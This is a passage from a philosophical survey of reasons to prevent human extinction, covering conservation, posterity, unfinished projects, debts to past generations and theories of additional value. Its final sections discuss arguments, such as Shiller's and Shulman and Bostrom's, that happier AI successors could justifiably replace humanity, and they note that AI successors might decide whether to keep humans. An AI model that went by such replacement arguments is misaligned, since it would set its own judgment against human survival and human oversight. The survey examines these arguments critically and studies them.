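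Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, also relies on attachment. We become attached to things that form part of our lives, and losing them is painful, so we have a reason to favour something that somebody is attached to over something that nobody is. This sensibly explains why a town should not casually demolish its old library, but it does not extend easily to human extinction. If everyone died suddenly, nobody would be left to feel the loss. The pain would matter in a slow extinction, but as a reason to spare the last generation grief rather than to keep humanity going for its own sake.

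Nebel's own proposal, object-affecting conservatism, applies to things that have what he calls status-value, meaning they are worth caring about for their own sake. On this view, we have a reason to preserve such a thing when and because this is good for it, even if something equally worth caring about could take its place. This explains why pleasures are replaceable, since we care about them for the sake of the person who feels them. The view also does not apply to the Nazi Party, because although things can go well or badly for the party, it is not worth caring about for its own sake.

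The proposal also explains why we have no matching reason to create things. Nebel extends the idea that creating a person does not make her better off to everything that can fare well or badly. A friendship can go better by lasting longer, but starting a friendship does not benefit it. If humanity is like a friendship, we benefit it by keeping it going, but we do not benefit possible people by creating them.

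Nebel's proposal therefore offers the best explanation of the two halves of Frick's position, but only if things can go well or badly for humanity itself, as well as for the people in it. Nebel is inclined to accept that things can be good or bad for ecosystems, sculptures and friendships, though he does not insist on it. On a stricter view, only beings with feelings can benefit from anything. Object-affecting conservatism would then give us reason to protect each living person but not humanity itself, so the argument would again rest only on the interests of people alive now.

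### Could new people cancel what we conserve?

Mogensen thinks philosophers have overstated the conservative case for preserving humanity. One of his doubts is about combining Frick's argument with the intuition of neutrality, which holds that adding people is in itself neither good nor bad. Humanity can survive only by adding people, and neutral additions can cancel good things, which may include the good of humanity's survival.

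Three possible futures show how much conserved value it would take to prevent this:

- A: Nobody else is born, and humanity ends.
- B: A billion more people live with a well-being of 2 each, and they keep alive the arts, the sciences and everything else that makes humanity worth conserving.
- C: The same billion people live with a well-being of 6 each, but they lose all of that.

Suppose conserving humanity's valuable features is worth as much as 3 billion units of well-being, and suppose that well-being levels of 2 and 6 are both in the neutral range. B is then worth 5 billion units beyond what the present generation has, and C is worth 6 billion, so C is better than B. But C is not better than A, since it only adds neutral lives and the valuable features disappear in both A and C. B is therefore not better than A either, because if it were, C would also have to be better than A.

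For B to be better than A, the conserved features would have to be worth at least 4 billion units, the difference between a billion lives at 6 and a billion at 2. With ten billion people, the minimum would be 40 billion. So the larger the surviving population, the more the conserved features must be worth for survival to be better than extinction. The argument no longer works if everyone already lives at the top of the neutral range, but we can't count on that.

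Frick's best reply is that his argument is about how we should respond to humanity, and does not have to show that survival makes the world better. If A and B are incommensurate, the goodness of outcomes does not favour either, and a reason to keep something valuable can still decide between them. This reply preserves the conclusion that we ought to prevent extinction, but it may leave us unable to say that extinction would make the world worse, which many people thought was what the argument was meant to show.

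Cohen would probably have accepted that consequence, because he thought conservatism was incompatible with always trying to bring about the best outcome. Mogensen thinks the two are compatible, because we can rank outcomes partly by how long valuable things last in them. But anyone who ranks outcomes this way has to compare A, B and C again, and faces the same problem.

### Is humanity worth cherishing?

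Mogensen also questions Frick's first premise. Cohen wanted us to conserve things that are valuable on the whole. He did not think an unjust institution was a proper object of the conservative attitude, even if it had fine buildings and charming customs. Humanity also has both good and terrible qualities, so it may not be valuable on the whole.

Suppose the future will contain so much suffering that the total view favours extinction. Mogensen thinks conservatism probably would not give us a reason to carry on anyway, even though it gives us a reason to keep a statue when we could have a better one. If humanity's survival would lead to that much suffering, this is strong evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole.

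His inference is too quick in one respect. Suffering that humans cause is evidence against their worth in a way that suffering they undergo is not. A humanity that lived in comfort by torturing others might not be worth caring about at all, but a friend in constant agony is as worthy of love as ever. Loving her may still mean wanting her suffering to end, even if her life ends with it. Similarly, if future lives were miserable enough, humanity would still be worth caring about, but the reason to keep it going would no longer hold.

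Mogensen quotes the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who wrote in 1989 that, after the Holocaust, it “now would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended”. Nozick's exact meaning is uncertain, but Mogensen suggests he was denying that it is fitting to cherish humanity as we might cherish the Grand Canyon or the paintings of Fra Angelico.

An obvious reply is that particular people committed the Holocaust, not humanity as a whole. Their victims were human too, as were the neighbours who hid them and the soldiers who died fighting the regime. It would be perverse to tell the survivors of a genocide that their species had become less worth preserving because of what others did to them.

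That reply is right about guilt, but it does not fully answer Nozick, because Frick's argument relies on what humans as a species are capable of. If we credit humanity with Bach's music because it shows what human beings can do, it is hard to leave out the death camps on the grounds that only some human beings built them. Organising a genocide even requires some of the same abilities as building a hospital, including planning, language, technical skill and loyalty to a group.

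A defender can accept this and still argue that humanity's ability to recognise evil counts in its favour. Humans abolished slavery in law almost everywhere after practising it for thousands of years, and people who had never met a slave campaigned to end it. A species that can judge and change its own conduct is more worth keeping than one that can't. But this argument makes humanity's worth depend partly on how it uses that ability. The defence would weaken if humanity knew about some great cruelty and continued it for centuries.

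### Counting the other species

Conservatism itself supports another argument against humanity. Many people think that species and ecosystems have final value, and humans are destroying them quickly. Mogensen cites research by Anthony Barnosky and colleagues, who found that over the last 500 years, species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have died out at least as fast as in the five great mass extinctions. If this continues, the losses could match one of those extinctions in as little as three hundred years.

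People who care only about the total amount of value can take some comfort in the thought that new species may replace those we lose. The tropical rainforests we now want to save arose as a result of the asteroid impact that caused the last mass extinction. The biologist Chris Thomas suggests that human activity may bring about another great burst of new life, and Mogensen notes that new plant species are already appearing at unprecedented rates. But conservatives can't take much comfort from replacements, because they want the valuable things that already exist to survive.

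So anyone who wants to keep humanity because it is an irreplaceable species has to explain why the thousands of other irreplaceable species it threatens do not count for more. If a gallery catches fire and we can save either one painting or ten of similar quality, we should save the ten. A conservative may reply that humanity's capacities make it worth far more than any other species, and that may well be true. But a conservative cannot comfortably rely on this reply, since the statue case was meant to show that greater value does not automatically justify destruction.

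A better answer is that a painting can't put out the fire, but humans can stop destroying other species, and only humans can protect them from dangers such as asteroids. So the damage gives us a very strong reason to change how we live, and it supports letting humanity die out only if we are convinced that we will never change. Anyone who accepts this answer has to take both obligations seriously, because it would be inconsistent to cite the final value of a species as a reason to save ourselves and then treat the loss of other species as minor.

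### How much the reason weighs

The conservation argument still gives us a reason to keep humanity going, but only if humanity is valuable on the whole and future lives would be good enough that continuing is not cruel. The argument is also weaker for people who think that only beings with feelings can benefit from being preserved. But neither Lenman's objections nor the Mirrored Histories case shows that the end of humanity would not matter. They mostly leave open whether humanity's value comes from its history, its prospects or its existence now, and an asteroid next year would end all three.

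Cohen did not say how much weight this reason carries, so we have to judge its strength by what it could justify. Suppose everyone freely decided to have no children. Few people would think that the value of humanity entitled a government to force anyone to have them, so the reason seems weaker than a person's right to control her own body. But it could justify heavy public spending to help people who want children to have them. Governments already pay to maintain old cathedrals and to teach languages that only a few thousand people speak, usually without asking whether the money could produce something more valuable. If cathedrals and languages are worth the expense, we should probably spend at least as much to preserve the only beings who can use them.

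## Reasons from past generations and unfinished projects

In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard quote an example of Frick's in which each generation dies and vanishes without trace before the next is born. The species survives, but Frick thought it would lose much of what seems valuable about humanity, including its sense of history, its traditions and the relationships between parents and children. If he is right, people who want humanity to last partly want a connection between generations. Several philosophers base a reason to prevent extinction on that connection, hoping to avoid the claim that extra happy people make the world better.

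### What we need from later generations

In *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler asks you to imagine that you will live a full life and die peacefully, but that thirty days after your death an asteroid will destroy the Earth. He conjectures that most people who knew this would grieve and also lose confidence in the value of much of what they do. Someone looking for a cancer treatment that is decades away would have little reason to continue, and Scheffler suspects that even writing novels would come to seem less worthwhile.

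This doomsday scenario kills everyone you love who outlives you, and that alone might explain the despair. Scheffler therefore adds an infertility scenario, based on P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. It resembles Glover's drug case, without the drug's benefits. Nobody dies early, but James's characters still become apathetic, and Scheffler finds that believable.

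Scheffler notes that we get on with our work even though we know that everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century. He concludes that if the absence of later people would upset our lives more than that knowledge does, then in one respect the existence of strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, summarizes this as the claim that we value the future even more than the present, although our behaviour may suggest that we hardly value future generations at all.

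The conjecture is a prediction about human psychology, and a novel is weak evidence for it. People often adapt to terrible news better than they expected. Even if everyone did despair, they might be wrong to think their activities had lost their value.

*Why should we care if humans die out?* (Sinclair, 2020) describes Scheffler's view of how different activities depend on posterity. Medical researchers and political activists work towards goals that they may not live to see. Philosophy, sport and religion get some of their meaning from belonging to a longer history. Teaching and conservation pass something on, so they need somebody to receive it. A cancer researcher's work fails if nobody survives to take the drug, even if she never learns that extinction is coming. A dinner with friends loses nothing if humanity dies out afterwards. A pianist's performance falls in between, because the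 music sounds as good as ever but the tradition it belongs to is about to end.

Even a cancer researcher's work does not depend on humanity surviving for very long. In a scene from *Annie Hall* that Scheffler discusses, a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because nobody thinks an end that remote makes homework pointless. A cancer treatment needs patients within the next century or two, and a literary tradition may need readers for some centuries more, but it is hard to think of any present project that would suffer if humanity ended in ten thousand years instead of a billion. People living just before the end would want successors as much as we do, but that would be their interest, and we would need some other reason to care about it. Our projects don't require a large population either, only enough people to use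 the medicines and keep the traditions going.

Scheffler's later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, adds further reasons. One is that we seem to love humanity, since the thought of its imminent extinction grieves us, and people want what they love to flourish. Another is that we value particular things, such as a language or a sport, and valuing them partly means wanting them to last. A third is a kind of reciprocity, since later generations depend on us for their existence and living conditions, and we depend on them for the meaning of much of what we do.

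Reciprocity looks like the weakest of these. Later people do not choose to do their part, and if we ended humanity, they would never exist for us to let down. We would only have damaged our own interest in having successors. Love supports a longer future, because people who love something do not usually set a date after which it may end. But loving humanity is not a reason to want more people to exist, just as loving a friend is not a reason to want more friends.

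Sinclair thinks climate activists could use these reasons because they avoid the puzzle in Parfit's case of Clare. Climate policy affects who is born, so the people who inherit a ruined planet can hardly complain that we made them worse off. The interests of people alive now don't raise this problem.

However, somebody with no attachment to humanity or its traditions would have none of these reasons. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, notes that Scheffler also offers a reason, independent of attachment, to try to extend the chain of generations into the indefinite future in conditions where people can flourish. But this reason relies on the value of humanity itself, so it faces many of the same objections as Frick's argument.

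### Work left undone

A humanity that kept all its traditions and never learned anything new could satisfy most of Scheffler's reasons. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wanted more than that, writing in 1978 that human history had been an exciting story, with long-term endeavours not yet complete, and that it would be a shame if it stopped soon. He denied that the happiness of possible people gives us any reason to create them. He regarded his wish for humanity to continue as a personal preference and did not claim that others ought to share it.

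In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) tries to turn Bennett's preference into a reason. He distinguishes perpetuation-value, the value of continuing something, from progress-value, the value of completing it or getting closer to completing it. Science can have progress-value because it has a goal, a systematic understanding of nature. He assumes that art has no such goal. Picasso reportedly said after seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. If art has no goal, it makes no sense to ask whether finishing it would be good, though we can still ask whether it would be good for art to continue.

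Having started a project is not enough to give us a reason to finish it. A climber has no reason to reach the summit merely because she is halfway up, and humanity has no reason to complete a worthless project. Knutzen also thinks that a goal gives humanity a reason to continue only if it is one that makes life worth living, such as knowledge or beauty. Justice is a reason to make institutions fair if people exist, but he does not think it is a reason for people to exist. Feeding the hungry may be more urgent than launching a space probe, but only a goal like finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere gives us a reason to keep humanity going.

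Leaving out justice seems too strict. The admirers of ideal goods whom Parfit describes counted progress towards a just world community among humanity's highest achievements, and creating one would be at least as hard as completing physics. Someone can accept that injustice ends when there are no more people and still think it would be a shame if humanity died out without ever having lived justly.

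Knutzen argues that this kind of progress has a value separate from well-being. Discovering a unified theory of all physical forces would still seem meaningful even if it made future people no happier. This value can matter when we choose between futures. Humanity might last five thousand years with twenty billion people at a time and make little progress in science, or last ten thousand years with five billion at a time and come close to completing it. If everyone lives for a century and is equally well off, the first future contains a trillion lives and the second half a trillion. The total view favours the first, but Knutzen's view gives us some reason to choose the second. More people could still be useful if they helped to complete the science.

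Knutzen raises the worry that this makes human history like a pattern of lights that people stretch across the Earth, beautiful from space but never seen by anyone. Making such a pattern would be pointless. He replies that the people who do science care about it and find meaning in taking part, though he accepts that this won't persuade someone who thinks only well-being matters. Science also has an audience, unlike the lights, because if our descendants complete physics, at least some of them will understand it.

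Unlike happiness, a project can be completed, leaving nothing further to gain. Knutzen accepts that if humanity ever completes all its worthwhile projects, this reason will no longer count against extinction. Bramble's contented last generation is in that position. Knutzen does not think this is a fatal problem, because he thinks there can be other reasons to prevent extinction.

Physics may never be finished, because nature may be too complicated for us to understand completely. Scientists could then keep making smaller and smaller discoveries forever. New projects can also replace old ones. But on Knutzen's view, we have a reason to complete only the projects already under way, not to start new ones just to have something to complete. If our descendants finished physics and then took up a task that needed a thousand years, they would gain a new reason to survive for another thousand years.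 The case for survival would then depend on what people happen to have started. This may seem strange, but something similar happens in individual lives. A woman who starts a novel at eighty has a new reason to want to reach eighty-two.

### What we owe the dead

Kavka thought that if everyone freely agreed to be sterilised, the agreement would be unfair to no one. Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), reply that such an agreement would wrong people who are already dead. Many of our forebears gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the good of later generations, and causing extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

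Their main example is a man called Jeff who needs a new liver. Michael, a stranger, gives Jeff part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people would think Jeff wronged Michael by wasting the gift. More generally, Kaczmarek and Beard propose that if someone goes beyond their duty and makes a great sacrifice, reasonably judging that it will enable you to achieve a greater good, you wrong them if you fail to promote that good. They call this the Unfinished Business Account, but unlike Bennett, they are concerned with what we owe people, not with completing projects.

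In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns criticised Kaczmarek and Beard's claim that a person who makes a sacrifice for you entrusts you with making the most of it. She replied that trust requires an agreement, and the dead never made one with us. In her example, you give your neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will save it for their children's education, and they spend it on a new kitchen. She does not think they have betrayed your trust.

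Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours do betray the giver's trust, but may have a good enough excuse. She trusted them to respond to moral reasons, not to carry out her wishes, and giving up the kitchen might be too great a sacrifice to expect of them. The example is hard to judge, partly because a new kitchen is a reasonable use of money. If the neighbours had burned the money, many more people would probably say they had wronged the giver, even without any agreement.

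Finneron-Burns also argued that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. Somebody who died in 1944 to free her country has already given it eighty years of freedom. Is that enough, or do we fail her if the country does not last another million years? Kaczmarek and Beard reply that there is no cut-off, since a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile. In their view, how much we must do depends on how much difference we would make, how much we would have to give up and how willing we would be to give it up anyway. They also hold that a past sacrifice can never oblige us to make a greater one.

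These limits keep the duty from becoming too demanding, but they do not set an end date. If every additional good life makes past sacrifices more worthwhile, the duty favours a longer future without limit, and it also favours a larger population. In the example of the two planets, settling the second should honour the dead just as well as staying twice as long on the first. Kaczmarek and Beard do not base the duty on the wishes of the people who made the sacrifices, so it would not matter if those people never thought about other planets. Kaczmarek and Beard could avoid this result by putting more weight on goods that depend on continuity, such as the survival of a culture.

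Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes we can benefit people by creating them. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that it does, but they think a life can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. They point out that we already talk this way about harm, when we say it would be bad for a child to come into existence only to suffer. They also mention our gratitude to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who disobeyed military orders during Cold War false alarms and so prevented nuclear weapons from being fired. Many people alive today would never have been born if there had been a nuclear war, so Petrov and Arkhipov did not make them better off than they would otherwise have been, yet it seems right for these people to be grateful.

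Gratitude has other possible explanations. People born since the Cold War can be thankful on behalf of their parents, whom a nuclear war might have killed. But Kaczmarek and Beard need to claim only that the lives of happy future people would be good for those people and would count towards making past sacrifices worthwhile. They do not say that we have a duty to create such people, or that such people make the world better. Someone who rejects even the weaker claim, as Bramble probably would, can still think we owe something to the dead, but will have trouble explaining how future people help us meet that obligation.

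### The value of reasoning

Perhaps human survival matters because later people would think, deliberate and act for reasons, rather than because they would be happy or owe a debt to earlier people. Clifton, in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, examines the view that postponing extinction matters if it ensures that rational activity continues. He was looking for an alternative to the appeal to total happiness, but he concludes that this view faces similar objections in an even stronger form. One objection is that we have reason to help existing people become rational, for example by giving a child a good education, but not to create more people so that there will be more reasoning.

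Clifton's complaint that a dystopia might contain more happiness than a utopia also has a parallel for rational activity. A police state can be full of it, with officials drawing up plans, informers weighing their options and prisoners working out how to escape. Happiness is at least good for whoever has it, but an interrogator's skill in choosing questions may be good for nobody.

If the amount of rational activity matters, two inhabited planets are better than one, and this view supports expansion much as the total view does. If it matters only that rational activity never stops, humanity should last as long as possible, but one small community of philosophers would be enough, which would satisfy few people who fear extinction.

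### One life at a time

Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard think that humanity's survival has some value, or that we have some reason to secure it, beyond the well-being of future people. Fanciullo calls these theories additional value views. He finds them initially more attractive than the alternative, which judges humanity's future only by the sum of well-being in it, as the total view does. But he thinks they have trouble explaining how great the additional value is.

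This additional value cannot outweigh every amount of suffering. If all future lives would be miserable, with no chance of improvement, Fanciullo thinks extinction would clearly be better, as long as nobody died early. He expects defenders of additional value to agree, since they generally say that future people should flourish or at least have lives worth living. He also expects them to prefer extinction if every future life would fall just short of being worth living, but survival if every life would be just barely worth living.

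Fanciullo then moves from the bad future to the good one by changing one life at a time. He imagines people being born indefinitely, but the arithmetic is easier with a million lives, each with a well-being of either 1 or −1. Extinction counts as 0. The table shows what each future is worth if the additional value of survival is 0, 1, or 100,000.

| Lives barely worth living | No additional value | Additional value of 1 | Additional value of 100,000 |
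|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000,000 | −999,999 | −900,000 |
| 400,000 | −200,000 | −199,999 | −100,000 |
| 450,000 | −100,000 | −99,999 | 0 |
| 499,999 | −2 | −1 | 99,998 |
| 500,000 | 0 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 1,100,000 |

Without additional value, survival is better than extinction if more than half of the lives are worth living. An additional value of 1 changes the verdict only when good and bad lives balance exactly. Fanciullo thinks it would be odd to call humanity's value "final" or "ultimate" if that value were less than the difference between one barely good life and one barely bad one. With an additional value of 100,000, survival is better if more than 450,000 lives are worth living. Fanciullo then asks why the threshold should be there rather than at 430,000 or 470,000, and he doubts that anyone could give a principled answer.

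A pluralist, who thinks that well-being and something else both matter, can reply that this difficulty arises whenever we weigh different values. Someone choosing between a better-paid job and one near her elderly parents has no formula for how much money their company is worth, but that does not mean it is worth nothing. Fanciullo concedes that he has not shown additional value views to be false, since there could be a fact about where the line is even if we cannot find it. He thinks our inability to find it should still make us suspicious, especially since judging the future by well-being alone always gives a clear answer.

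But that answer is so clear only because every life in the example already has a number. In a real future, some people might enjoy music and friendship while others endured torture. To add up their well-being, we would have to decide how many pleasant lives make up for one life of torture, and we have no principle for deciding that either. Pluralists do have an extra weight to settle, so Fanciullo's suspicion has some force, but they are not the only ones who must set weights without a principle.

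Fanciullo also considers the reply that some futures are incommensurate with extinction. A pluralist might say that survival is better than extinction if at least 500,000 lives are worth living, worse if fewer than 400,000 are, and neither better nor worse if the number is in between. But this replaces one unexplained threshold with another, because the pluralist must still explain why survival becomes worse just below 400,000. The pluralist could answer that survival is worse only when no life is worth living. Fanciullo reasonably rejects this, because one barely good life among so many bad ones should hardly change our opinion of the whole.

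The lines might be better described as vague. If we remove grains from a heap of sand one at a time, nobody can say which removal stops it from being a heap, but heaps still exist. Vagueness explains why pluralists can't name the exact life that makes the difference. They should still be able to say roughly where the line falls, and so far they have hardly tried.

Pluralists can also say that survival has additional value only under certain conditions, such as that the good lives at least balance the bad ones. In 2024, Fanciullo objected that this additional value would be relatively tiny, because it would make survival better than extinction only when good and bad lives balanced exactly. But this objection confuses how often a value settles the comparison with how large it is. If survival has an additional value of 300,000 units under this condition, people now alive should be willing to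 give up 200,000 units of their own well-being to secure a future in which good and bad lives balance, whereas they should give up nothing if only well-being matters. In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), Fanciullo concludes that many conditional views avoid the recent attacks entirely, though he thinks these views still have a challenge to meet.

Some of these views have a good reason to require that future people live well. Kaczmarek and Beard can say that if someone gave her life so that her grandchildren could live well, her sacrifice fails to achieve its purpose if they live badly. Scheffler wants the chain of generations to continue in conditions where people can flourish. The requirement is harder to justify on Knutzen's view, since scientists could complete physics even if they were unhappy.

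A strict condition still has the implausible result that making one person's life slightly worse can greatly reduce the value of the future. With 500,000 good lives, the future is worth 300,000. If one of those lives becomes barely not worth living, the additional value disappears and the future is worth −2. The additional value could instead fall gradually, from 300,000 when 500,000 lives are worth living to nothing when only 400,000 are. Survival would then be better than extinction as long as more than 440,000 lives were worth living. But a pluralist who chose a different rate of decline would get a different threshold, so the problem of finding the right weight returns.

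How much the additional value matters also depends on whether it grows with the length of the future. Humanity can complete science only once. If doing so were worth 100,000 in a future of a trillion lives, survival would be better than extinction only if more than 49.999995% of those lives were worth living, almost the same threshold as counting well-being alone. If instead each generation of a million people added another 100,000 by continuing the chain, the threshold would stay at 45% however long humanity lasted. So even for someone who values scientific progress very highly, it may justify a few generations of slightly unhappy people but hardly affect the comparison over a million generations.

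## What would have to survive: humans, changed descendants or AI successors

If our descendants redesign their bodies, or AI systems take over running the world, people who all want humanity to survive may disagree about whether it has.

The simplest definition, a biological one, equates humanity with the species *Homo sapiens*, which goes extinct when its last member dies. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, tests this definition with three cases in which the species lives on. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. In the second, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, so nobody can make art, do science or use complex language. In the third, every human being lives a wretched life, perhaps under a worldwide tyranny. She suspects most people would think humanity was over in all three.

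Frick's example of humans living like mayflies, in generations that never meet, raises a similar doubt. A million years of such generations could still contain a great many happy people, and anyone counting good lives should count theirs like any others. But someone who wants to keep humanity's languages, sciences and traditions would find hardly anything left, because no history could be longer than a lifetime.

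Human bodies are not enough for everything people want from survival, but they might still be necessary. Bostrom thinks they are unnecessary, because he defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Ord's definition includes any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. Finneron-Burns disagrees with both and defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so humanity ends if the bodies or any of these qualities are lost.

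| Who exists in the future | *Homo sapiens* | Intelligent life from Earth | Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans who live like mayflies | Survives | Survives | Doubtful |
| Humans who cannot reason | Survives | Ends | Ends |
| Humans who all live wretchedly | Survives | Survives | Ends |
| Enhanced posthumans | Depends on the changes | Survives | Depends on the changes |
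| Uploaded human minds | Ends | Survives | Ends |
| AI successors | Ends | Survives | Ends |

Suppose the worldwide tyranny falls after two hundred years and people begin to live well again. Because Finneron-Burns's definition includes flourishing, it implies that humanity went extinct and then came back. It seems more natural to say that humanity survived a terrible period, and that flourishing is part of what makes its survival worth wanting.

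For conservationists, the natural test is how closely later beings resemble us. For people who care more about which values govern the future, Mogensen suggests asking how those beings came to differ from us. On this approach, our descendants can become as different from us as they like, provided that we could endorse each change along the way, especially each change in values, which roughly means that the changes have to happen for good reasons.

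Imagine that in three hundred years nobody feels jealousy. In one history, people argued about it for generations, experimented with living without it and were glad to see it go. In another, employers found that workers without jealousy quarrelled less, and secretly put a drug in the water. The people at the end may be exactly alike, but they changed for a good reason only in the first history.

It is hard to say whose approval should count. The drugged people may be delighted with the result, so their approval is weak evidence that the result is good. Our own approval isn't decisive either, since many of our values are probably mistaken, and a medieval bishop would have rejected much of what we consider progress. Mogensen still thinks our values may be the best starting point we have. The alternatives are to leave the future to natural processes, which aren't guided by any values, or to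 whatever values a successor species happens to have.

### Enhanced and uploaded humans

Posthumans here are descendants of ours who have used technology to go far beyond present human abilities. If their lives are good, expansion-based reasons support a posthuman future at least as strongly as one with unchanged humans. Bostrom says that even if our descendants could no longer interbreed with people like us, the transformation “might well be very desirable”.

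Conservation arguments give a less definite answer, because it depends on what changes and how much. Restorers can clean a painting and repair a patch of it, but if they keep repainting, they will eventually have made a new picture. If people live to three hundred without arthritis but still fall in love, argue about politics and read Homer, almost everything that seems worth keeping about humanity will have survived. Very little of it will have survived if they have merged their minds and have no use for friends. If the change is gradual, a great deal may be lost even though nobody can name the day on which humanity ended.

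An upload is a mind transferred from a brain to a computer, which then carries out the same processes that the brain cells did. Bostrom describes a successful transfer as one that preserves the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. If the number of good lives is what matters, a happy upload is as valuable as a happy person with a body.

People alive now would also have to worry about whether they would survive uploading. Suppose a scanner could copy your mind without harming you, and you could then talk to the upload. If a technician proposed to kill you on the grounds that you would live on in the computer, you would probably object. It is unclear why you would be any better off if the scanner destroyed your brain while copying it. Some philosophers think a person survives wherever the same memories and character continue. If they are wrong, uploading everyone with a destructive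 scanner would kill eight billion people and replace them with copies.

Whether humanity would survive uploading depends partly on whether it is more like a painting or a symphony. A perfect copy of a Vermeer is not the original, but an orchestra playing from a new copy of the score is playing the same symphony. Languages, sciences and legal systems are like the symphony, and uploads could carry them on without a break. Bodies are more like the painting, so Finneron-Burns counts universal uploading as the end of humanity. Frick's reasons for valuing humanity allow a different conclusion, since uploads could have the capacities he mentions, such as rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons and a sense of history.

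### Happier successors

AI successors need not be copies of human brains. If such systems are conscious and live well, the expansion argument gives no reason to prefer humans to them. It may even favour them, because they might produce far more well-being from the same resources.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. They suppose, for example, that the energy one person uses in a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which would be 120 times as much life for the same energy. Digital minds could also be happier. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having any more offspring, while no single meal can help it reproduce nearly as much, so evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Engineers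 could design minds without that imbalance.

How large an advantage digital minds could have over humans depends on what makes a life good. If a good life consists of things like friendship and achievement, digital minds could have deeper friendships over much longer lives and carry out projects too intricate for any human. If it consists of getting what you want, engineers could build a mind whose only wish, that at least fourteen stars exist, is already satisfied. That example is probably a stronger reason to doubt the theory than to believe such a mind would have a good life. But Shulman and Bostrom describe many possible routes to super-beneficiaries, and only one has to work for their argument to hold.

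On views that put great value on creating good lives, never creating super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe, even if ten billion contented humans lived on. If super-beneficiaries already existed, simple utilitarianism would require us to give them everything and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful.

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument:

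1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish.
2. We could design them to live much better lives than ours while using fewer resources.
3. If we can make later generations much better off without giving up very much ourselves, we ought to, even when our choice changes who will exist.
4. Therefore, once we can create such minds, we should arrange for humanity to die out and use our resources to support them.

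Shiller imagines each human generation choosing to be smaller than the last, with artificial children for company. He does not want anyone to kill people or stop them from having children. To support the third premise, he points out that most of us think it wrong to enrich ourselves by warming the planet, even though many of the people who will suffer would not otherwise have been born. He cannot find a principled distinction between refusing to make the future worse and agreeing to make it better.

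Rejecting the total view, on which an extra happy life improves the world, is not enough to avoid Shiller's conclusion. The argument resembles Parfit's case of Clare, who will have one child either way and ought to have the one with the longer life. If the next century will contain either ten billion humans with a well-being of 10 or ten billion artificial people with a well-being of 30, someone who is neutral about adding people can still think it would be better for the happier ten billion to exist.

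The third premise requires that we sacrifice little, which is doubtful. Many people want human children very much, and Scheffler's infertility scenario suggests that a last generation might lose confidence in much of what it does. Artificial heirs could relieve some of that despair if they cared about our music and finished our research. But Shiller gives little reason to expect people to feel about them as they would about their own grandchildren.

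Shiller spends more time on the objection that human imperfections make life richer. He replies that we could give artificial minds whatever imperfections are good for them, even gambling problems. Some would prefer to improve humans, but he says that starting from scratch will probably be easier and that even perfect humans would need farmland. Others might want to keep humans for diversity. Shiller thinks artificial minds could be more varied than we are, but he allows that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

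Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that is more generous to humans than preserving a token population. They compare giving all resources to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. If the resources were only the Sun's energy, 0.01% would still be about 200,000 times as much power as reaches the Earth. Humanity could live very well on that, and on the total view, only one ten-thousandth of the value would be lost. A strict believer in that view should still want the last 0.01% to go to super-beneficiaries, since it could support a vast number of digital lives. But a person who is unsure which view is right, or who wants to avoid a fight, has good reason to accept the compromise.

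### Why a better successor can still be a loss

The successors Shiller describes are a much harder case for the conservation argument than an asteroid, because they might make up for the loss of humanity. To object to them, a conservationist needs both the claim that humanity is valuable and something like Cohen's thesis that we have a reason to keep a valuable thing even when a better one could replace it.

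People might say that intelligence matters only in human bodies, and flourishing only when humans enjoy it. Finneron-Burns sympathises, but thinks they have to explain why the bodies matter if machines could write novels and prove theorems. One explanation she offers, from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, is that we feel a kinship with our own kind, so it matters to us which species does these things, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe.

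Shiller compares this attachment to bias in favour of one's own race or sex. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. The warning is fair if someone claims that AI minds matter less than ours. But a Welsh speaker can want her language to survive without thinking that English speakers matter less or that English is worse. Knowing that her great-grandchildren will read better books in English would not console her much. Similarly, a person can give happy AI minds their full moral weight and still count the end of humanity as a loss.

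Kinship does not help to answer how much the loss should weigh against their happiness. It also gives AI successors no reason to keep us, which could be a serious problem if they decide. To persuade them, we would have to appeal to a value in humanity that even a visitor from another galaxy could recognise.

### Successors with no experience

AI systems might become able to run a civilization without having any experiences. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life from Earth, so by his definition humanity would have survived even if only these systems remained. But if well-being requires experience, a galaxy full of them would be no better than an empty one.

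If the machines had no experiences, a conservationist would also find little to value in their survival. They might keep every museum open, but nobody would enjoy the paintings. They might complete physics, but Knutzen's case for finishing it relied partly on the meaning that scientists find in their work, and these machines would find none.

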